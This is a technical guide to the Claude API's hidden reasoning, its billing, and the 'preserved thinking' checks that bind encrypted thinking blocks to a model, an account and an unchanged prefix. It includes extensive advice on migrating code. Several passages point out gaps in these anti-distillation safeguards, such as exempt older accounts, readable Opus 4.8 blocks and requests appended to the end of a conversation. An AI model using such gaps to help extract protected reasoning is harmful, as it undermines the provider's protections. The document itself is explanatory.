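With recent models, the customer also pays for the reasoning again in later requests, because it stays in the conversation and Anthropic bills it as input, like the rest of the text. On Opus 5.5, the 6,000 tokens add 2.4 cents to each later request at the normal input price. The cost falls to about an eighth of a cent if the API can read them from its cache, a store of recently processed text. The customer doesn't pay again for thinking blocks that the API removes before they reach Claude.

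Hidden reasoning also counts towards max_tokens, the limit a developer sets on the length of a response. If the limit in the example above were 5,000 tokens, Claude would reach it before starting its answer. The customer would pay 10 cents and, under "omitted", receive no text. Anthropic advises developers to raise the limit or lower the effort setting.

Since 27 May 2026, the API has reported how many of the billed tokens were reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* recommends that developers monitor this number to track costs. Customers can use the count to see how much of a bill came from reasoning, and to compare effort levels on the same task. They can't check the count themselves, because they don't have the full reasoning text.

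### From full reasoning to an empty field

Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, exposed much more of its reasoning. It came out on 24 February 2025, and Anthropic advertised in its *Claude Platform release notes* that the model could show its extended thinking step by step. The API returned the full text of this thinking, except for parts that safety systems redacted. Anyone with an account could collect reasoning traces by asking questions and saving the responses.

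The largest restriction came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and the API began to return summaries of the reasoning, with the full reasoning encrypted in the signature. Anthropic said at the time that summaries kept the full benefit of the reasoning while "preventing misuse". Its help page on preserved thinking now gives distillation as the reason for encrypting the blocks.

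Sonnet 3.7 continued to return its full reasoning until Anthropic retired the model on 19 February 2026. Distillers could therefore collect complete traces openly for almost a year, although for most of that time the traces came from a model that was no longer Anthropic's best. Anthropic had announced the retirement in October 2025 as part of its routine replacement of old models, so there is little reason to connect it to the accusations of distillation that the company made against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax four days after the model was retired.

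Anthropic then let developers hide the summary as well. It added the display setting on 16 March 2026 and described "omitted" as a way to get faster streaming. This was opt-in at first, but Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, was the first generally available model to omit the summary by default. Developers who moved from Opus 4.6 without changing their settings stopped receiving summaries, with no notice in the response that the default had changed.

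The new default does little to stop a determined distiller, who can restore the summaries with one line of code. It may have more effect on transcripts obtained from others, such as those SenseTime allegedly bought, because transcripts made under the default contain no readable reasoning unless Claude repeated it in an answer. Anthropic's stated reason for the default is speed, so any protection against distillation may be a side effect.

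Fable 5 followed on 9 June, with thinking always on and the summary hidden by default. According to the release note, the API never returns the raw chain of thought. The same rules applied to Fable 5.1 in September and to the Opus line with Opus 5.5 later that month. Haiku 5.5, released in October, also hides the summary by default, but developers can still turn its thinking off except at the highest effort levels.

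Progress updates slightly offset the limits on visible reasoning by giving people watching an agent some idea of its work, but they are less informative than the summaries that Opus 4.6 returns by default. Fable 5 could already write these updates, and the September beta let developers show them without showing any reasoning.

### Full reasoning by contract

When Anthropic introduced summaries, it told customers in its documentation to contact the sales team if they needed the full reasoning of Claude 4 models "in rare cases". The offer still appeared in a version of the page that covered Claude Haiku 4.5, so it lasted at least until October 2025. Anthropic did not publish the conditions for access or the number of customers who obtained it.

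The current documentation no longer includes the offer and describes what customers see as "never the raw chain of thought". Customers therefore have no public way to get the full reasoning of Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 or any other current model. Private arrangements could still exist, since the statement is only about display settings, and Anthropic could have kept its promises to earlier customers without advertising them to new ones.

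Any surviving contracts under the old offer would cover few models by now. That version of the page listed Haiku 4.5 and four other models as returning summaries. Of those four, Anthropic retired Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in June 2026 and Opus 4.1 in August, and it scheduled Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on 30 November. A contract for a newer model would also be hard to reconcile with the word "never" in the Fable 5 release note.

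Researchers may have one remaining way to read full reasoning traces, through the retired model Sonnet 3.7. When Anthropic retired the model, it said researchers could ask for continued access through its External Researcher Access Program. Those who get access can read the model's reasoning in full if it still works as it did before.

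## How the API checks reasoning that is sent back

When a customer's software sends thinking blocks back, the API applies the rules of preserved thinking to decide which of them Claude may use.

The API first uses a block's signature to confirm that Claude produced it. If the customer's software has cut the signature short, altered it or left it empty, the API rejects the request. A genuine block then has to pass up to three more checks:

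| Check | Question | What the API does if the answer is no | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model check | Can the model that receives the request read this block? | Drops the block | model_binding_mismatch |
| Account check (blocks from some models only) | Did this account, or a linked one, produce the block? | Drops the block | organization_binding_mismatch |
| Prefix check | Is everything before the block unchanged? | Returns a 400 error or drops the block, as the developer chooses | prefix_binding_mismatch |

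A 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request, means the customer gets no answer from Claude. When the API drops a block, Claude answers without that reasoning and the response looks normal. If developers add an extra line to the request, the response lists each dropped block with its reason code. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends logging these entries when testing an application.

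Anthropic doesn't publish the order in which its servers run the checks, but it says that a block the model or account can't use never causes an error. If a block would fail both the model check and the prefix check, the API drops it.

It makes practical sense to treat a changed prefix more strictly than a change of model, because a changed prefix usually comes from the developer's own code and an error makes the problem visible. A conversation can move to another model without any change in that code, for example when a routing service picks a cheaper model for an easy question, and an error would then break a working application. The choice between returning an error and dropping the block doesn't affect the protection, because Claude never sees the failing block in either case. It does matter to the developer, because Claude may have to repeat the reasoning in a dropped block.

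### A clock in the system prompt

The prefix of a thinking block is everything before it in the request, namely the system prompt, the tool definitions and the earlier messages. Even a harmless difference in the prefix makes the check fail.

Suppose the shop's help desk runs on Opus 5.5, through an account opened in September 2026. The software writes the current time into the system prompt so that Claude can tell customers whether the phone line is open. A customer sends messages at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:05. The shop has set the API to drop blocks that fail the check, so the conversation can continue.

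The first request contains a system prompt with the time 10:00 and the customer's first message. Claude returns block 1 and an answer. For the second request, the software writes a new system prompt with the time 10:02, then adds the first message, block 1, the first answer and the second message. Claude produced block 1 after a system prompt with the time 10:00, so the prefix no longer matches and the API drops the block. Claude can still read its first answer, but not the reasoning behind it. Claude then returns block 2 and a second answer.

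By the third request the system prompt gives the time as 10:05, which matches neither block:

| Request | Time in the system prompt | Block 1, produced at 10:00 | Block 2, produced at 10:02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Does not exist yet | Does not exist yet |
| 2 | 10:02 | Fails | Does not exist yet |
| 3 | 10:05 | Fails | Fails |

Both blocks fail in the third request because each prefix runs from the very start of the conversation. Let $S$ be the system prompt, $T$ the tool definitions, $M_1$ and $M_2$ the customer's first two messages, $B_1$ the first thinking block and $A_1$ the first answer. The prefixes of the two blocks are

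$$P_1 = (S, T, M_1)$$
$$P_2 = (S, T, M_1, B_1, A_1, M_2)$$

$P_2$ contains everything in $P_1$, so if the software changes the system prompt, the tools or the first message after Claude has produced both blocks, both prefixes change. If it changes only $M_2$, block 1 still passes and block 2 fails. An edit invalidates the reasoning that follows it and leaves earlier reasoning usable. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that when the API drops blocks, it removes the first one that fails and every thinking block after it.

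The system prompt is the worst place for text that changes, because every reasoning block comes after it. In the help desk example, the changed clock invalidates two blocks. If an agent thought before each of forty tool calls, a changed clock would invalidate all forty blocks. Progress updates have signatures too, so Claude would also lose their full text.

Thinking blocks are part of the prefix. Outside tool use, a developer may leave out reasoning from earlier turns, but removing a block between two others counts as a change.

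With the default setting, the shop's conversation would have stopped at the second request. The error message reads that the block "is bound to a different conversation", which may confuse a developer who has changed only a clock. It also includes the position of the failing block, here messages.1.content.0, which is the first part of the second message because the count starts at zero. According to Anthropic, the message usually ends with what changed, such as the system prompt. Sending the same request again produces the same error, because the two prefixes still differ.

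Testing can easily miss this kind of fault. If the clock shows only hours and minutes, two requests sent within the same minute have identical system prompts and pass the check. If the system prompt contains just the date, the check fails only in conversations that continue past midnight.

### The same conversation with the time appended

The shop can avoid the failures by moving the time from the system prompt to the end of each request. The API accepts instructions from the developer between other messages. Anthropic calls these instructions mid-conversation system messages, and the software can add one with the current time after each customer message.

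The first request now contains a system prompt without a clock, the customer's message and a note that it is 10:00. The second request repeats all of this unchanged, followed by block 1, the first answer, the customer's second message and a note that it is 10:02. The third continues in the same way:

| Request | Time notes in the conversation | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | Does not exist yet | Does not exist yet |
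| 2 | 10:00, 10:02 | Passes | Does not exist yet |
| 3 | 10:00, 10:02, 10:05 | Passes | Passes |

Block 1 passes because the new text comes after it. The outdated notes have to stay. If the software deleted the 10:00 note from the second request, block 1 would fail, because Claude produced the block with that note in its context. Changes to tools and instructions need similar replacements.

### What the prefix check prevents

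The prefix check makes an encrypted block useless if the text before it has changed. It is meant to stop distillers from editing conversations to recover hidden reasoning, a technique Anthropic describes as common.

The check compares two versions of a conversation regardless of why they differ, so it treats a distiller's edit the same as a change caused by the shop's clock. This causes problems for developers who edit conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them. But it also lets developers work out in advance whether a block will pass, which they couldn't do if the result depended on a judgment of the request's purpose.

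The prefix check also doesn't restrict new text at the end of a conversation, so a request for Claude to repeat its reasoning would pass. Anthropic relies on a separate extraction classifier to catch such requests. The prefix check doesn't stop someone from copying a complete conversation to another account either, because nothing before the blocks has changed. The account check covers that case on some models.

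### Moving between models

Fable 5.1 is more capable than Opus 5.5 and costs two and a half times as much, so a developer may want to use both in one conversation. On the Claude API, Fable 5.1 can read thinking blocks from Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's.

Suppose a conversation starts on Fable 5.1, moves to Opus 5.5 for the second turn and then returns to Fable 5.1. At the second turn, the API drops Fable 5.1's reasoning block, so Opus 5.5 sees the earlier messages but not the reasoning behind Fable's reply. Opus 5.5 then produces its own block. At the third turn, Fable 5.1 can read both blocks if the developer's software has kept sending the whole conversation. The first block is available again because the API dropped it only from the second request and didn't change the developer's stored copy. The block from Opus 5.5 also passes the check, because Anthropic doesn't count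 the dropped block as a change to the prefix.

The table below shows which current and recent models can read each other's blocks on the Claude API. In October, the table would not have included Fable 5.2.

| Block produced by | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Can read | Can read | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Haiku 5.5 | Can read | Can read | Can read | Cannot | Can read |
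| Sonnet 5.5 | Cannot | Can read | Can read | Cannot | Can read |
| Opus 5 | Cannot | Cannot | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Opus 5.5 | Cannot | Cannot | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Fable 5.1 | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Can read | Can read |
| Fable 5.2 | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Can read |

Fewer combinations work on some cloud platforms. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5 only through the Claude API.

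In most of the table, reasoning can move to a more capable model but not to a less capable one. Anthropic says it restricts transfers from more advanced models to less capable ones "with weaker safeguards". If a less capable model could read Fable's reasoning, a distiller could try to extract it there, where fewer protections apply. For example, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safety classifiers cover more categories of request than Opus 5's. Opus 5 is one of the two models that can take over when Fable 5.2 refuses a request, and neither can read Fable 5.2's blocks.

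Anthropic's early descriptions gave a different rule. When it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic said that a block works only on the model that produced it or a newer one. But Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, can't read blocks from Fable 5.1, while the older Fable 5.1 can read blocks from Opus 5.5. Capability therefore explains the rule for these two models better than age does.

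But capability doesn't explain every cell. Fable 5.1 can't read blocks from Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, although it is more capable than either. Its age doesn't explain this, because Opus 5.5 is also older than both models and can read their blocks. Anthropic gives no reason for the restriction, and concern about weaker safeguards doesn't explain it.

The top row of the table shows a larger gap in the protection. Every Claude model can read blocks from Opus 4.8, which has neither the prefix check nor the account check. Opus 4.8 is also the model that Anthropic accused Zhipu of distilling. Preserved thinking protects the reasoning of newer models, which is presumably worth more to a distiller, but it doesn't make older models harder to copy.

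### Moving between accounts

Blocks from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If another account sends such a block, the API drops it and the request continues.

One of the two reasons Anthropic gives for this check is privacy. Claude's reasoning can include private details from a conversation, and someone reading a transcript can't see which details an encrypted block contains. Suppose a programmer posts the full record of a Sonnet 5.5 session in a public bug report. A stranger who copies it into another account can continue from the visible messages, but Claude can't access the reasoning. Without the account check, an unaltered copy would pass the prefix check, and Claude could use the reasoning in its next answer.

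The other reason for the account check is to prevent distillation. After Anthropic bans an account, its owner still has the transcripts and could try to continue them from a new account, but the check makes their thinking blocks useless on any other account. This matters most against groups that use many accounts, because each ban also cuts them off from the encrypted reasoning they have stored from that account but not yet extracted.

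An account here means an organization on the Claude API, an AWS account on Amazon Bedrock, or a Google Cloud project on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same parent organization on its own platform, or to the same AWS or Google Cloud organization. A company with separate AWS accounts for testing and live use can therefore move conversations between them if both are in the same AWS organization. A contractor who gives a client stored conversations from an unrelated account can't pass on the reasoning.

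Whether the API checks the account depends only on which model produced the block. If one account produces a block with Sonnet 5.5 and an unrelated account sends it to Opus 5.5, the API drops it, although Opus 5.5 could otherwise read it. Blocks from Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 can move between accounts.

A narrower rule covers part of this gap. As of December 2026, Anthropic says the API can leave out a reasoning block from another account if that account is "no longer in good standing". The rule applies to requests to all Fable and Mythos models, Opus 5 and the three 5.5 models. The API can therefore leave out reasoning from a banned account even where the full account check doesn't apply. But the rule has no effect while the original account is in good standing, so it does little to stop a distiller Anthropic hasn't identified or to protect the privacy of an ordinary customer whose transcript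 leaks.

### Which models and accounts the checks cover

The model check applies to all accounts on every model in the table below. On most of these models, whether the prefix check applies depends on the account's age. Whether the account check applies depends on which model produced the block.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Prefix check, accounts created from 31 August | Prefix check, older accounts | Account check on its blocks |
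|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | Only if the developer opts in | No |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | Only if the developer opts in | No |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | Only if the developer opts in | Yes |
| Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | Only if the developer opts in | Yes |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When Anthropic announced its new defenses on 12 October, the first four models were already available, and none of them enforced the prefix check on older accounts by default. The account check had existed for only two weeks, since the release of Sonnet 5.5. Every model released since then has had it. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 do not, probably because they were released earlier.

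Anthropic said it started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. This makes sense if distillers have to keep opening accounts to replace banned ones. New accounts are also less likely to have existing software that the check would break. But a distiller with an older account that Anthropic hasn't caught could still send edited conversations to Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

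The API still checks for changed prefixes on older accounts, but it only records them and passes the block to Claude. Since 14 September, developers have been able to request that the response include these cases, labelled "thinking_mismatch_allowed", so they can find edits in their own traffic before the check is enforced on their accounts. Developers with older accounts can also opt in to enforcement by choosing what happens when the check fails.

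The cut-off date can also affect established customers. Because each Google Cloud project counts as an account, a company that has used Claude there for years would first face the check when it starts a new project. Companies that make software for other developers probably have old accounts themselves, so their tests may succeed while their newest users get errors.

In early September, Anthropic said it planned to enforce the prefix check for every account on future models. It then released three more models that kept the exemption for older accounts, before ending it with Fable 5.2. An older account can therefore lose the exemption by changing models. If its software edited a conversation on Fable 5.1 without causing an error, the same conversation can produce one when it moves to Fable 5.2.

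The prefix check also counts more things as changes for blocks from Fable 5.2. Some applications use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, to connect Claude to outside servers that supply their own lists of tools. If a server's list changes between requests and the developer hasn't fixed the list, blocks from Fable 5.2 fail the check, while blocks from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 still pass.

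Older accounts can avoid the stricter rules for now by staying on earlier models. Anthropic's reference page *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists that model as "legacy", with retirement no earlier than 1 September 2027. The exemption could last until then unless Anthropic changes the rules for that model.

OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, tells its customers that enforcement for Fable 5.1 depends on which provider handles the request.

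The table omits Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic's documentation has been inconsistent about whether the model runs the prefix check. Mythos 5.1 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers it only to approved organizations. In early September, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5.1 did not run the check, and in October it still left the model out of the list of those that did. By December, Anthropic listed Mythos 5.1 among the models with preserved thinking, for which the API runs the prefix check on every request that sends back thinking blocks.

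Anthropic most likely added the check to Mythos 5.1 after the October list, although its release notes up to 9 November don't mention this. The check doesn't seem to apply to Mythos 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock, because Anthropic warns customers there that the error for a changed prefix on Mythos 5.2 is a breaking change from Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's list of account dates also omits Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether older accounts are exempt. The account check does not cover Mythos 5.1's blocks.

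## Changing an application to work with preserved thinking

An application works with preserved thinking if it only adds text to the end of a conversation and sends back everything earlier unchanged. Many applications already do this. The others need changes wherever they rewrite, insert or delete text earlier in the conversation.

### Finding out whether an application is affected

A developer can answer four questions in order and stop at the first that rules the application out.

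1. **Does the developer's own code assemble the requests?** People who use Claude Code, Claude.ai or Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, don't need to do anything. Anthropic says the same of Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on its servers, and of the Claude Agent SDK, a code library for building them.
2. **Does the application use a model that runs the prefix check?** These are Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Developers who use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft should assume that the check applies there too. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about Mythos 5.1, so developers who use that model should test it.
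3. **Does the check apply to the account?** Accounts created before 31 August 2026 are exempt by default, except on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. To find out, a developer can change an earlier message in a test conversation and send it without any special settings. An error that mentions a missing beta header means that the API enforces the check on that account.
4. **Does the code change anything before a thinking block?** This is the hardest question, because the change may happen in a library or in code that someone wrote years ago.

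For the last question, Anthropic recommends recording the exact requests from a few normal turns, including one where the application shortens the conversation or changes its tools. Apart from the new messages at the end, each request should match the one before it byte for byte. The developer can then run a normal session with the API set to drop failing blocks, and log which ones it drops. In automated tests, it is better to have the API return an error instead, so that any edit makes the test fail.

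Developers can run these tests from an account of any age, because choosing a setting for failed blocks enables enforcement for that request. This matters for companies whose customers use their own API keys to run the company's software. The API's token-counting function runs the same check, so developers can also test a request without generating a response from Claude. Anthropic provides a prompt that has Claude Code search a project for places that change earlier text.

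### Replacing the edits

The table lists the common edits and their replacements. Some replacements are beta features, and a request that uses one must include a beta header, which is an extra line that names the feature.

| What the code does now | What to do instead | Beta header |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the system prompt, for example with a new date | Append a mid-conversation system message | None |
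| Inserts a reminder and deletes it from the next request | Append a system message that expires, and leave it in the history | `mid-conversation-system-clear-at-2026-08-21` |
| Adds or removes tools in the tool list | Append a system message with a `tool_addition` or `tool_removal` block | `mid-conversation-tool-changes-2026-07-01` |
| Replaces old turns with a summary but keeps recent ones | Have the API write the summary | `compact-2026-09-04` |
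| Deletes old tool results | Have the API clear them | `context-management-2025-06-27` |
| Links to a file whose contents can change | Upload the file once and refer to its ID | None on the Claude API |

**System prompts.** An application can append instructions later, as the shop did with the time. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, Claude treats the appended text as a system instruction, not as something the user wrote.

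**Tools.** An application can declare every tool it might need at the start, then add or remove individual tools with system messages. Since 22 September, a system message can also contain a tool's full definition, so the developer doesn't have to know every tool in advance. This option requires the header `inline-tools-2026-09-15` and works only on the Claude API. If the developer also adds the header `mcp-client-2026-09-15`, the option covers tools from outside servers that use the Model Context Protocol. The response then includes a record of each server's tool list, and sending that record back keeps the list fixed.

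The check compares the contents of a linked image or document, not its address. A link can change every hour without causing a failure if it still leads to the same file, but a fixed link to a chart that updates daily will make later blocks fail the check.

The developer can safely change the effort level or the limit on response length, or remove thinking blocks from earlier turns as long as they remove the oldest first.

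### Shortening long conversations

Compaction means replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary to save space. Anthropic considers compaction in customers' own code the most likely reason an application needs changes.

Suppose an agent has completed 30 turns. Its software summarizes the first 25 and keeps the last 5 word for word, including their thinking blocks. Claude produced those blocks after reading 25 full turns, and now a summary stands in their place, so all the kept blocks fail. Anthropic describes three ways to handle this in the developer's own code:

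- **Summarize everything.** The software replaces the whole history with one summary and adds the new message. No old thinking blocks remain, so nothing can fail. Anthropic recommends this method and says it works about as well as more elaborate ones for most tasks.
- **Keep recent turns without their reasoning.** The software keeps the text and tool calls of the last few turns but removes their thinking blocks.
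- **Summarize in the background.** The agent continues working while the software prepares the summary. Blocks from those extra turns also fail once the summary replaces the old text, so the software has to remove them or tell the API to drop them.

Since 14 September, developers have had a better option on the Claude API. An application can request a summary, which the API returns in a signed compaction block. Later requests start with this block in place of the messages it covers. Anthropic says that recent turns can follow the block word for word and that their reasoning can stay valid. The agent can keep working while the API writes the summary. On other cloud platforms, where this feature may not be available, summarizing everything is the simplest method.

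If old tool results take up most of the context, the developer may not need a summary. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains how the API can clear them before the conversation reaches Claude. By default, the API starts clearing once the input exceeds 100,000 tokens, keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results, and replaces each older result with a short placeholder. The application still stores and sends the full history. The prefix check compares what the application sends, so clearing results on the server never makes a block fail the check.

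Clearing a result invalidates the prompt cache from that point on, so everything after the first cleared result has to be processed again. Developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time, so that the API doesn't repeatedly reprocess all of that to save a few hundred tokens. The API can clear old reasoning in the same way. If the developer turns this feature on without specifying how much to keep, only the latest turn keeps its reasoning.

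A developer's own code cannot delete single turns from the middle of a conversation without making every later block fail.

### One request before and after the fix

Suppose the shop runs its help desk on Fable 5.1, through an account opened in September 2026. Its software adds a reminder not to promise a delivery date after each customer message, and deletes the reminder from the next request to save tokens. The second request of a conversation changes as follows:

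| Part of the second request | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tools | Same as in request 1 | Same as in request 1 |
| Customer's first message | Same as in request 1 | Same as in request 1 |
| First reminder | Deleted | Same as in request 1 |
| Thinking block 1 | Fails | Passes |
| First answer | As received | As received |
| Customer's second message | New | New |
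| Second reminder | New | New |

After the fix, the software sends each reminder as a system message with an expiry setting:

```json
{
  "role": "system",
  "content": "Do not promise a delivery date.",
  "clear_at": "next_user_message"
}
```

When the customer writes again, the API stops showing the old reminder to Claude and stops charging for it, so the shop saves as much as it wanted to save by deleting the reminder. The shop's software still has to send the reminder in every later request.

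### Choosing between an error and dropped blocks

Developers make this choice with the setting `prefix_mismatch_behavior`, which can be "error" (the default) or "drop_block". To use it, the developer adds this line to the request's headers:

```text
anthropic-beta: thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01
```

The setting goes in the body of the request:

```json
"thinking": {
  "type": "adaptive",
  "block_binding": {"prefix_mismatch_behavior": "drop_block"}
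}
```

With the header, the response also includes a list called `input_transformations`. Each entry for a dropped block gives its position and the reason code for the check it failed. An empty list means the API dropped nothing. The code `prefix_binding_mismatch` indicates an edit that the developer should find, while `model_binding_mismatch` is normal after a change of model.

An error is better during development, and in any application where a changed prefix can only be a bug, because the developer finds the fault before it raises the bill. Dropping blocks is better in a live service where a failed request would leave a customer without an answer, or when the application deliberately discards reasoning at a known point, such as a summary. Anthropic advises dropping blocks as a stopgap while fixing the code, because Claude may write many more output tokens without its earlier reasoning.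 Someone also has to read the log, or the fault can go unnoticed for months.

For developers with exempt accounts, "drop_block" turns on enforcement, so Claude loses reasoning it would otherwise have kept. These developers can find edits in live traffic by sending just the header and looking for entries labelled `thinking_mismatch_allowed`.

A developer can also handle the error without the setting by removing all thinking blocks from the history and retrying once. The API doesn't accept the setting for Sonnet 5.5 with thinking set to "between_tools", its lowest level, or for Haiku 5.5 with thinking turned off, so in those cases this is the only way to recover an edited conversation.

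### What dropped reasoning costs in a 40-turn session

The cost depends mainly on how often the code changes the prefix. The example below uses an agent on Fable 5.1 that makes 40 requests, each ending in a tool call.

An edit can increase the bill because Claude may have to repeat reasoning it can no longer see, which adds output tokens. It also increases the bill by making the prompt cache less useful. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the API compares the start of each request with text it recently processed and reuses only an exact match. A change in the system prompt therefore forces the API to process almost everything again.

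In December 2026, Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens, $50 per million output tokens and $0.25 per million tokens read from the cache. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to different AI providers, storing text in the cache for five minutes costs 1.25 times the input price, which comes to $12.50 per million tokens.

The remaining numbers are assumptions:

- The system prompt, tools and task come to 20,000 tokens.
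- In each turn, Claude writes 1,500 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token tool call, and the tool returns 2,000 tokens.
- Less than five minutes pass between requests, so the cache doesn't expire.
- A single change to the system prompt, at request 21, makes Claude write 10,000 extra tokens to replace its lost reasoning. The software then removes the 20 old blocks from its history.
- If the system prompt changes at every request, Claude writes 1,000 extra tokens each time after the first request, and the API can't reuse anything from the cache.

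In the first case, request $k$ contains $20{,}000 + 4{,}000(k-1)$ input tokens. All but the last 4,000 come from the cache, except in the first request. If the system prompt changes every time, the API drops all earlier reasoning, so request $k$ contains $20{,}000 + 2{,}500(k-1)$ tokens, and the API has to process all of them again. Over 40 requests, that is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{40} \bigl(20{,}000 + 2{,}500(k-1)\bigr) = 2{,}750{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

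| | History only grows | System prompt changes once | System prompt changes every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input processed and stored | 176,000 tokens, $2.20 | 252,000 tokens, $3.15 | 2,750,000 tokens, $34.38 |
| Input read from the cache | 3,744,000 tokens, $0.94 | 3,258,000 tokens, $0.81 | None |
| Output | 80,000 tokens, $4.00 | 90,000 tokens, $4.50 | 119,000 tokens, $5.95 |
| Total | $7.14 | $8.46 | $40.33 |

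Changing the system prompt once adds $1.32 to the cost of the session, even though Claude loses the reasoning from 20 turns. This fits Anthropic's statement that dropping thinking blocks once has little effect. Changing the system prompt every time makes the session more than five times as expensive. Only $1.95 of the increase comes from repeated reasoning, and almost all the rest comes from the lost cache.

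The changing system prompt would lose the cache even without preserved thinking. On an older account, where the blocks still reach Claude, the bill would be $53.00. Dropping the blocks is cheaper because the API doesn't charge for input it removes. With these numbers, Claude would have to write more than 7,500 extra tokens per request before dropping the blocks cost more than letting them through. But an agent without the blocks can't see its earlier reasoning, and the example doesn't count mistakes or extra turns that may result.

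Developers whose code changes the system prompt at every request therefore have a good reason to fix it, even if their accounts are exempt. In this example, the fix cuts the cost from $53.00 to about $7, plus a few cents for the appended messages. The totals would differ for an agent that writes much more reasoning or pauses for more than five minutes.

### Switching models and using routers

When a conversation moves to another model, the application should keep sending the full history, including thinking blocks the new model can't read. Anthropic advises against keeping a separate history for each model. If the application removes the unreadable blocks, that reasoning is lost even if the conversation later returns to a model that could have read them. The developer can also lose the fallback credit that Anthropic gives when another model takes over a refused request, because the credit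 requires an unchanged request.

Three details can still cause errors or lost reasoning:

- Some older models don't accept mid-conversation system messages. The software should leave them out of requests to those models but keep them in its stored history. If it deletes them for good, the prefix will have changed when the conversation returns to a newer model.
- Requests that worked on an older model may contain the thinking setting "enabled", which all models with preserved thinking reject. The developer should change it to "adaptive" or leave it out.
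- If another company's model writes a turn, the software should add that turn at the end as ordinary text and tool calls. Claude's earlier reasoning then stays valid.

A router can switch models without any action by the developer, so the same rules apply. OpenRouter passes prefix errors on to its customers. Customers who want blocks dropped instead must choose that setting themselves, though OpenRouter adds the beta header automatically.

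A gateway can also change a request on its way to Claude. In July 2026, LiteLLM fixed a bug in how it handled system messages, which had broken prompt caching for customers. The bug predates preserved thinking, but similar rewriting could now make blocks fail even if the application itself never edits anything. Developers who use a gateway should therefore compare the requests it sends, if they can, as well as the ones their own code produces.

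### Moving between accounts and cloud platforms

Moving to another account or cloud also requires the full history. Anthropic says signatures work across platforms, but only a linked account can use blocks from models with the account check. After a move to an unlinked account, the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

A company that plans to move live conversations between accounts can avoid this by first putting both accounts under the same parent organization, if its platform supports that. Otherwise, it can let running conversations finish on the old account and start new ones on the new account. Short conversations lose little either way. Claude Code users see the same brief slowdown if they switch accounts mid-session.

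### Removing secrets from a conversation

When an application has to delete a password, personal data or malicious instructions from its history, Anthropic tells developers to remove both the text and every thinking block after the first place it appears. Claude may have repeated the text in its reasoning, where the developer can't see it.

Suppose a shop's customer pastes a card number into the third turn of a six-turn conversation. The shop should delete the number and the thinking blocks from turns three to six. It can keep the blocks from the first two turns, which Claude produced before the number appeared.

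The prefix check does not reliably do this. On older accounts with Fable 5.1 or a 5.5 model, the API lets the later blocks through by default, so Claude could still read the card number in its own reasoning. Dropping blocks through the API keeps them from Claude but leaves the encrypted copies in the shop's database.

Anthropic recommends using only tool results to send files that the user wouldn't expect Claude to trust, such as a document from a stranger.

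### Other changes in the same migration

Developers who move to these models will encounter the other breaking changes below. Anthropic does not attribute any of them to distillation in its migration guide or release notes.

**Forced tool calls.** Developers could previously use the `tool_choice` setting to force Claude to call a tool, either any tool or a specific one. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and versions 5.1 and 5.2 of Fable and Mythos now reject such requests with a 400 error. OpenRouter explains that forcing a call makes the model skip its thinking and put its reasoning in the tool's inputs instead. That would also let customers read some of the reasoning, but neither Anthropic nor OpenRouter gives this as a reason for the change. Haiku 5.5 has preserved thinking and still accepts forced calls, which suggests that the ban on forced calls is separate from preserved thinking.

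Instead of forcing a tool call, developers can set `tool_choice` to "auto", name the tool in the instructions, and set `strict` to true in the tool's definition so that its inputs follow the required format. This makes a call likely but doesn't guarantee it, so the software should also handle a response without a tool call. Developers who forced a call only to get data in a fixed format can use the API's structured outputs.

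The new models reject unusual values of `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k`, which control how predictable the wording is. With the API version of 21 October 2026, setting any of these parameters causes an error on every model.

**Prewritten openings.** Developers can't write the first words of Claude's answer. This restriction began with the 4.6 models, so it affects only applications moving from older models.

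**Data retention.** Fable and Mythos models require Anthropic to keep data for 30 days. Companies that have an agreement with Anthropic that it will store none of their data need Anthropic's express permission to use these models.

Fable 5.1 may make one tool call at a time where Fable 5 made several at once, which adds turns and raises costs. Anthropic suggests a short reminder to combine independent calls, which the application can send as a system message that expires.

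### Symptoms, causes and fixes

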